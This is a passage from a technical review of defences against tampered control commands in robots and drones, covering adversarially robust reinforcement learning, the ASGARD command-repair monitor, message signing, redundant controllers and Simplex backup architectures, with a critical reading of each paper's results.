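In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) showed that the choice of α matters by training policies under mixing with α = 0.01 and α = 0.2. The weaker adversary did not reduce normal performance. The stronger one reduced it considerably on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but in most tasks it made the policies more robust to changes in the robot's mass. Performance generally fell as α rose from 0 to 0.2, though not steadily, so finding a good value requires training several times.

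Their method, A2P, adjusts α during training. It starts at 0.1 and compares the distance between the two players' commands with a running average of earlier distances. According to the paper's formulas, α rises when the adversary's command is closer to the policy's than usual and falls when it is further away. This keeps the disturbance at a fairly even level. (The paper's verbal explanation seems to describe the opposite rule in one place.)

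On four simulated robots, A2P performed close to ordinary training under normal conditions in most tasks. The team then tested the policies with 121 combinations of mass and friction per robot, and A2P did better overall than either ordinary training or a fixed α. Picking α at random within a suitable range worked less well. The team didn't test the policies against altered commands. The only attack they report is on A2P's observations, and they don't compare the result with any other method.

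*LiRA* (2024) also tunes the adversary automatically, and it trained a policy on a real walking robot for 160 episodes, or about 80 minutes. In the first half, the method kept the disturbance at the level of ordinary noise while the robot learned basic movement, and it made the disturbance stronger later. When given a large simulated push, the robot made its joints less stiff and walked in the direction of the push. This is a sensible response to an outside force, but it might help an attacker who wanted to steer the robot.

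### REFORMA's simulated drones

In *REFORMA*, Hsu, Meng and colleagues (2024) applied action-robust training to drones. Their policy commands a direction and a speed, which a lower-level controller converts into speeds for the four motors. The adversary mixes its own commands into these velocity commands, not into the motor signals. All the flights were simulated.

Training against a single adversary can leave a policy with a narrow or overly pessimistic strategy, so REFORMA uses ten. In each round, the attacker is one of the three that currently reduce the policy's reward most. This idea comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), which found that updating every adversary rather than only the worst few gave poor results, even against the worst adversary from the policy's own training group. Hsu and colleagues compared several group sizes on a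 hovering task. With ten adversaries, the policy scored 0.27 under a learned attack when trained against only the worst one, 0.38 when trained against the worst three, and 0.33 when trained against the worst five.

REFORMA also varies α between 0 and 0.012 from one episode to the next, along with the drone's mass, size and drag. The policy isn't given α or these physical properties during a flight. A second network, the *adaptation module*, uses data from the last 300 steps to summarise the conditions in eight numbers for the policy. Its input includes the drone's states, the commands the policy issued and the commands the drone executed.

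The team compared REFORMA with three other policies: one trained without an adversary, one trained against a single adversary and one trained against a group of ten. The last two used mixing with a fixed α of 0.01. For the hardest tests, the team trained a new adversary against each finished policy. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Disturbance | No adversary | One adversary | Ten adversaries | REFORMA |
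|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | None | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Hover | Random commands on one axis | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Hover | Learned adversary, α = 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hover | Learned adversary, α = 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Hover | Learned adversary, α = 0.015 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Fly through a gate | None | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
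| Fly through a gate | Random commands on one axis | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fly through a gate | Learned adversary, α = 0.005 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Fly through a gate | Learned adversary, α = 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Fly through a gate | Learned adversary, α = 0.015 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Unlike the 2019 tests, these include an adversary that tries to do harm. A policy that loses little to random commands can lose more than half its score to a learned adversary. REFORMA is the most resistant in every such test, including those with α = 0.015, a quarter higher than the largest value in its training, though its score of 0.25 at the gate is still poor.

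The weakest adversary, with α = 0.005, cut the ordinary policy's hovering score from 0.90 to 0.20, a surprisingly large drop. If its commands had the same range as the policy's, it could shift each component by at most 0.5% of that range. Random commands that took over a whole axis did less harm. Either hovering in this simulator is extremely sensitive to small changes in commands, or the adversary's commands had a wider range and α understates its strength.

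The adaptation module can read the executed command in a simulator, but on a real drone, something beyond the point of attack would have to report that command back in a form the attacker couldn't falsify. A drone with such a report could detect tampering by comparing the executed command with the one its policy issued, but the module would still help it decide how to keep flying. Without the executed commands in its input, the module did worse in both tasks, though varying α in training was already enough to beat the fixed-α group.

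Hsu and colleagues considered only unwanted changes in position and left disturbances in orientation for future work. The closest evidence from real flights comes from *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller* (2022), one of the papers that inspired the adaptation module. Its controller, trained entirely in simulation, flew two real quadcopters, one 4.5 times as heavy as the other. It adapted to sudden disturbances of up to a third of the drone's mass, but nobody altered its commands.

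### Training without a separate attacker

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) dispense with the adversary network, which is expensive to train and can learn too fast or too slowly. They add a second critic, which estimates the reward a policy would earn if the worst possible change hit every later command. Training updates this critic towards

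Q_adv(s, u) = r + γ · min Q_adv(s′, u′ + d), with |d| ≤ ε

where s′ is the next state and u′ is the policy's command there. The estimate at each step includes the worst case at the next, so harm from a planned sequence of changes works its way back to the first. To find the worst d, the method takes 15 to 20 small gradient steps. If the calculations are exact, the team proves, the critic converges to the policy's true worst-case reward and the policy never gets worse from one round to the next. As before, neural networks break that assumption.

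The policy learns from both critics, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary one. Sometimes a change that improves normal performance would reduce robustness, or the reverse. When this happens, the version of the method in the table below removes the part of each critic's gradient that opposes the other's.

The next table compares this method with ordinary training using the TD3 algorithm and with the 2019 method. The strongest attack used a critic trained specifically against each policy. The budget was 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on the other robots, where commands range from −1 to 1.

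| Robot | Training | Reward without attack | Reward under strongest attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Ordinary | 5,548 | 719 | 13% |
| Ant | 2019 method | 705 | 56 | 8% |
| Ant | 2025 method | 6,228 | 2,853 | 46% |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 3,953 | 740 | 19% |
| Walker2d | 2019 method | 2,616 | 1,070 | 41% |
| Walker2d | 2025 method | 4,725 | 1,172 | 25% |
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,155 | 621 | 20% |
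| Hopper | 2019 method | 2,865 | 806 | 28% |
| Hopper | 2025 method | 3,618 | 914 | 25% |
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary | 9,745 | 2,941 | 30% |
| HalfCheetah | 2019 method | 1,461 | 676 | 46% |
| HalfCheetah | 2025 method | 12,088 | 3,228 | 27% |

The 2025 method earned the highest reward in every case, but not always because it was more robust. On HalfCheetah, it kept a smaller share of its reward under attack than ordinary training did. It still came out ahead because its policy was better without an attack, but its lead under attack was smaller than the standard error of either result. The method clearly improved robustness on Ant. It also did so on Hopper when applied to PPO, another common algorithm, keeping 75 per cent of its reward under the strongest attack, compared with 46 per cent for ordinary PPO.

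The 2019 method did far worse here than in its own paper, losing 87 per cent of the normal reward on Ant and 85 per cent on HalfCheetah, even though the team reported the better of replacement and mixing for each test. The choice of baseline may be one reason. Tessler and colleagues built their method on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, and compared it with DDPG. If the new comparison used their original design, some of the gap comes from the older algorithm rather than the adversary.

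Training the second critic lengthened a full run on Walker2d from 1.87 to 5.41 hours. But the new method learned more from each step and matched TD3's normal performance after 2.70 hours.

The strongest attack in these tests searches for harmful changes the same way the training does, so the policies may have an advantage against it. An independent attack, such as the look-ahead attack, would be a fairer test.

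### The price of caution

Action-robust training can make a policy avoid risks that don't exist. For example, a robot might be able to cross a ledge in five steps and earn a reward of 10, or take a detour and earn 7. If it falls, it earns nothing, and any step the adversary controls makes it fall. If the adversary controls each step with probability α = 0.1, the robot gets across with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Crossing then earns 5.9 on average, so the robot learns to take the detour. If nobody attacks, it earns 3 less per trip than it would by crossing. With α = 0.05, crossing earns 7.7 on average, so the robot learns to cross.

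The experiments in which training against an adversary improved normal performance show that ordinary training had stopped short of the best policy, since the best policy without attacks couldn't lose to a more cautious one in attack-free tests. The adversary or the second critic helped find a better one. As ordinary training improves, this benefit may shrink, and the performance lost to caution may become easier to see.

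The training budget determines which attacks a policy handles best. Nie and colleagues trained Walker2d policies with different budgets, then attacked them all by changing their actions by up to 0.2. Policies trained with budgets between 0.20 and 0.25 were the most robust. Within the range they tried, smaller budgets worked better against weak attacks and larger ones against strong attacks, so a designer has to guess the attacker's strength when choosing a budget.

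Beyond a certain point, a better guess doesn't help either. In the one-step mixing task, the best fixed command earns (1 − 2α)², which is 0.64 at α = 0.1, 0.16 at α = 0.3 and 0 at α = 0.5, where the adversary can cancel any command. Training can't improve these figures, because the policy already issues the largest command it can. An attacker who sets the angle of an aircraft's ailerons, as Dayanıklı did, corresponds to α = 1, so the policy's command has no effect. Any defence has to act after the attacker changes the command, for instance by repairing it at run time.

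## Correcting corrupted commands during a drone's flight

ASGARD, which Salehi and Pattabiraman published in September 2026, repairs altered commands while a drone is flying. It places a small neural network, the *monitor*, between the policy and the motors. If an attacker changes a command before it reaches the monitor, the monitor estimates the policy's original command and sends that to the motors instead. The surgical robot's detector raised an alarm so that the robot could stop, but a drone can't stop its motors in mid-air. Action-robust training prepares a policy for altered commands but doesn't change them back.

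### A teacher that knows about the attack

The drone's policy issues four commands: pitch, roll, thrust and a gain that scales its overall speed. Salehi and Pattabiraman trained the system in two phases, because a simulator can supply information that a real drone lacks.

The first phase trains a *teacher* encoder, a network that condenses its input into 15 numbers, from which the policy computes its command. The input includes the drone's position, orientation and speeds, as well as which command the attacker is changing, by how much and for how long. A further output predicts the state the drone should reach next if the command arrives intact.

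At each step, the monitor receives the summary, the command after any tampering, and the predicted next state. It returns all four commands, and the motors execute them:

ũ = M(l, u′, ŝ)

Here l is the summary, u′ is the command that reached the monitor and ŝ is the predicted state. Training pushes ũ towards u, the command the policy issued, on a mixture of attacked and attack-free steps, so the monitor learns both to repair bad commands and to pass good ones through. The simulated drone executes the monitor's output, so a poor repair affects the rest of the flight.

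A real drone has no access to the details of an attack, so in the second phase a *student* encoder learns to produce the teacher's summary from the drone's motion and executed commands over the last 80 steps. A student monitor learns to copy the teacher monitor's corrections under the same attacks, while the policy does not change.

Unlike REFORMA's adaptation module, the student encoder doesn't need a separate report of the executed commands. ASGARD's monitor produces those commands, so the drone can record them, as long as nobody changes them afterwards.

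### Missions with altered commands

Salehi and Pattabiraman compared ASGARD with a plain learned controller and with ARMOR, a defence against false sensor data. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) had developed the teacher and student encoders for *ARMOR* to give a policy a usable summary of the drone's state even when a sensor is wrong. In their simulations, the drone completed 83 to 94 per cent of missions, depending on which of five sensors the attacker targeted, and never crashed. But they assumed that the attacker could not compromise the actuators or the onboard software, so ARMOR passes on the policy's commands unchecked. Salehi and Pattabiraman retrained ARMOR on altered commands for their comparison.

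The attacks added a bias to one command for up to 150 seconds, or to all four for up to 60 seconds. The table shows the share of missions completed, with the share that ended in a crash in brackets:

| Altered command | Largest bias | Plain controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 4 | 18% (69%) | 25% (57%) | 95% (0%) |
| Roll | 1 | 19% (80%) | 23% (75%) | 94% (0%) |
| Thrust | 5 | 61% (3%) | 68% (0%) | 97% (0%) |
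| Gain | 15 | 64% (35%) | 85% (14%) | 94% (0%) |
| All four | 1 each | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 67% (10%) |

When an attack altered one command, ASGARD completed 95 per cent of missions on average, compared with about 40 per cent for the plain controller and 50 per cent for ARMOR. The attack on all four commands used much smaller biases on pitch, thrust and gain than the single-command attacks did, although Salehi and Pattabiraman describe it as the worst case. They didn't test large biases on all four at once.

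ARMOR's poor results may partly reflect training problems. After 10 million steps, its reward was still fluctuating widely and was lower than ASGARD's after 2 million steps. A controller without a monitor can in principle cancel a steady bias, as the disturbance observer did in the earlier scalar plant. The comparison included neither a disturbance observer nor a policy from action-robust training, so it doesn't show that a drone needs a monitor to survive these attacks.

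The team also reports the drone's drift, defined as its average distance from the destination during the attack, but these figures are hard to interpret. A mission counts as a success if the drone comes within 5 metres of the destination without crashing. Under the thrust attack, 36 per cent of the plain controller's missions neither succeeded nor crashed. If those drones never came within 5 metres, the average drift across all missions should be at least 1.8 metres. The reported figure is 0.61 metres, so at least one definition must differ from what the team measured.

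To test unfamiliar attacks, the team trained each system on one altered command and attacked the others:

| Altered in training | Altered in the test | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 18% (81%) | 80% (12%) |
| Pitch | Thrust | 50% (10%) | 60% (6%) |
| Pitch | Gain | 80% (15%) | 91% (5%) |
| Gain | Pitch | 16% (82%) | 44% (10%) |
| Gain | Roll | 14% (86%) | 81% (18%) |
| Gain | Thrust | 64% (4%) | 96% (0%) |

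ASGARD did better than ARMOR every time, but training on one command didn't always help with another. After training on gain alone, ASGARD completed fewer than half of the missions with altered pitch.

In the last test, the bias on the roll command grew slowly, either continuously or in small steps. ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR crashed in every one. Salehi and Pattabiraman call these attacks stealthy, but the drone had no detector for them to evade. The test shows that ASGARD can handle a gradual change in one command.

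None of these attackers had learned to defeat the monitor. This is a serious omission, because trained adversaries did far more damage than random commands in the REFORMA tests. *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks* (2024) used computed attacks, which made a simulated quadrotor crash by stopping its motors or driving them to full power. With a countermeasure in place, the quadrotor completed all the missions it had previously failed.

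ASGARD has been tested only in simulation, on one quadrotor model. Salehi and Pattabiraman describe the monitor as light enough to run on board but give no running times, and they leave the move to real drones for future work.

### Would computing the command twice work as well?

Salehi and Pattabiraman don't compare the monitor with a simpler alternative, so I ask here what it adds over recomputing the command in protected memory.

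The monitor receives the same summary as the policy and is trained to output the policy's original command. If the policy is deterministic, a second copy of it could compute that command exactly from the summary. The copy wouldn't need the altered command, so the size of the attack and the choice of channel wouldn't affect its output.

The results suggest that the monitor relies partly on the commands it receives, perhaps most of all on those left unaltered during training. If it didn't use the commands, training on gain attacks would have prepared it equally well for pitch attacks.

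The drone's history also doesn't always reveal an attack. If the monitor repaired every command perfectly, the drone's motion and executed commands would show no trace of tampering. The student encoder can therefore recognise an attack only from the tampering that the monitor fails to correct. Repeating the missions with a copy of the policy in place of the monitor, which wouldn't need to recognise attacks, would show whether the learned repair has any advantage.

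In *CyFence*, Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) advise against putting a whole controller in protected memory, especially a learned one, because more protected code is harder to verify and each update gives attackers another way in. This is an argument for a small monitor, but ASGARD's monitor depends on the encoder's summary, so the encoder needs protection too.

The time needed to enter and leave the protected mode depends on the hardware. Longari and colleagues measured 12 microseconds on a microcontroller. Hegre and colleagues' flight network used less than a tenth of its 1.5-millisecond cycle, so a second pass would fit easily if its processor could switch that fast. But in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, Hasan and Mohan (2023) measured about 66 milliseconds per switch on a Raspberry Pi running Linux, which is more than 40 such cycles.

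Hasan and Mohan responded by checking a random selection of commands, so that an attacker couldn't know which ones would go unchecked. Their quadcopter controller issued five commands per cycle, and they checked two of them. Detecting an attack took two cycles on average, or 0.4 seconds at the controller's rate of only five cycles a second. That could be too late for a quadcopter with a stopped motor.

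A copy of the policy would share one of ASGARD's weaknesses. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the encoder, policy and monitor are safe in read-only memory. But the summary, the flight history and the predicted state change at every step, so they need writable memory, as the commands do. An attacker who can overwrite a command might overwrite these too, unless the designers protect them separately.

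If an attacker alters the monitor's output on its way to the motors, nothing repairs it. Salehi and Pattabiraman fairly describe the monitor's position as shortening the time available for tampering. RAVEN II had the same weakness, with a longer gap between its safety check and its motors.

### Defences at other points

Designers can also sign commands, compare several controllers or keep a simple controller in reserve. These defences protect different parts of the path. In the table, the "last check" is the monitor, the vote between controllers or the switch to the backup:

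| Point of attack | ASGARD | Signed messages | Redundant controllers | Simple backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio message to the drone | Not covered | Reject false commands | No help if all receive the same message | Limits the harm |
| The policy itself | Assumed safe | No help | Outvote it, if enough others are intact | Limits the harm |
| Command in memory, before the last check | Repairs it | No help | Outvote it, if enough others are intact | Limits the harm |
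| Command after the last check, including the motor wires | No help | Reject it, if the motor controller checks signatures | No help | No help |

*Signed messages* let the recipient confirm who sent a command. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describes how a drone and its operator share a secret key. The sender uses the key to add a 13-byte signature to each message, and the drone rejects a message if the signature doesn't match. A timestamp prevents an attacker from replaying old messages. Signing is off by default, and a drone with no key accepts every message even when signing is on. Radio-status messages and two kinds of collision-avoidance message never need a signature.

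Signing protects commands on their way to the flight computer, although it can't stop jamming. PX4 then computes motor commands, which are unsigned. Signing them wouldn't help if malware altered them first, because the altered commands would receive valid signatures.

A PWM pulse has no room for a signature, and many digital buses don't carry one even though they could. *Automated Fuzzing of Automotive Control Units* (2021) explains that the CAN bus, which connects the computers in most modern cars, dates from 1983 and has no authentication. Its checksum catches transmission errors, but a forger can calculate the right checksum for a false message. Industry guidelines now describe how to add authentication, but *Cyberattacks and Countermeasures For In-Vehicle Networks* (2020) warns that this takes computing power, delays messages and requires a way to distribute keys.

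Authentication also can't restore the original command. A motor controller that rejects a message has nothing new to execute, so the attacker has still blocked the command. On the unstable plant in the first worked example, rejecting the biased commands would have done more harm than executing them.

*Redundant controllers* compute the same command separately, and a vote identifies the one that disagrees. Longari and colleagues say this takes at least three controllers. In a *Byzantine* failure, a faulty controller behaves arbitrarily and may send different values to different recipients. *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems* (2010) reports that three controllers generally can't detect this kind of failure but four can. An attacker might make a controller behave this way deliberately, which strengthens the case for a fourth despite its weight and power consumption.

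Identical copies of a controller also have identical weaknesses, so malware that infects one may infect them all. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy is still vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. Using different software in each controller reduces this risk. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a proposal by DeMarinis and colleagues for a board that switches between two versions of a drone's firmware.

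### A simple controller in reserve

The *Simplex architecture* pairs a capable controller, which may be too complex to verify, with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A decision module checks the machine's state and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup can't recover. The backup can be very basic. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, it is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

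In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a real pendulum that a neural network kept upright. Their switching rule uses V = xᵀPx, which has the same form as the Lyapunov function in the jamming bound. They chose P so that the backup should be able to recover from any state with V below 1. The backup takes over when V reaches 1 and returns control to the network once V falls below 0.1, a gap that prevents constant switching.

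A single bad command could still take the pendulum from a safe state to an unrecoverable one before the backup responds. Guaranteeing safety would require predicting V one step ahead. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the safe region was cautious. The problem never arose in their tests.

The team also tested altered commands on a real rover. A neural network steered it along a corridor at up to 1 metre per second, and a simulated attacker doubled the network's commands. The team had isolated the network from the software that read the distance sensor and controlled the motors. Near the walls, that software limited the speed to 1.5 or 1 metre per second, and would have stopped the rover if it had come too close. The rover swerved more than usual but completed the course without an emergency stop.

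In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) flew a quadcopter that had a backup controller. The main controller sent motor commands 400 times a second to a protected part of the flight computer, which switched to the backup if the commands stopped arriving or the errors in the drone's orientation became too large. When the team shut down the main controller in flight, the backup took over. When they flooded the command channel with messages, the drone flew in widening circles until the backup steadied it.

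These attacks disrupted the flow of commands but did not change their values. The limit on orientation errors applies whatever the cause, so it might also detect altered commands. But a small bias could take the drone off course without tilting it far enough to trigger the switch to the backup. ASGARD tries to correct such a bias and finish the mission, while Chen and colleagues' backup provides only basic flight.

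Switching early to an unaltered controller can prevent most of the harm. Longari and colleagues simulated an attack on a car's anti-lock brakes that lengthened the braking distance from 62.9 to 90.7 metres. Their check detected the attack after 0.18 seconds and switched controllers, which reduced the distance to 63.9 metres.

The backup and the decision module must keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design loses its guarantee if a fault in the operating system stops either of them. *S3A* (2012) describes moving both to a separate chip, and cites Stuxnet as evidence that even a trusted controller can be compromised. But the backup's commands reach the motors over the same wires. If radio interference locks an aircraft's ailerons, the backup can't move them either, so the wires need shielding or other hardware protection.
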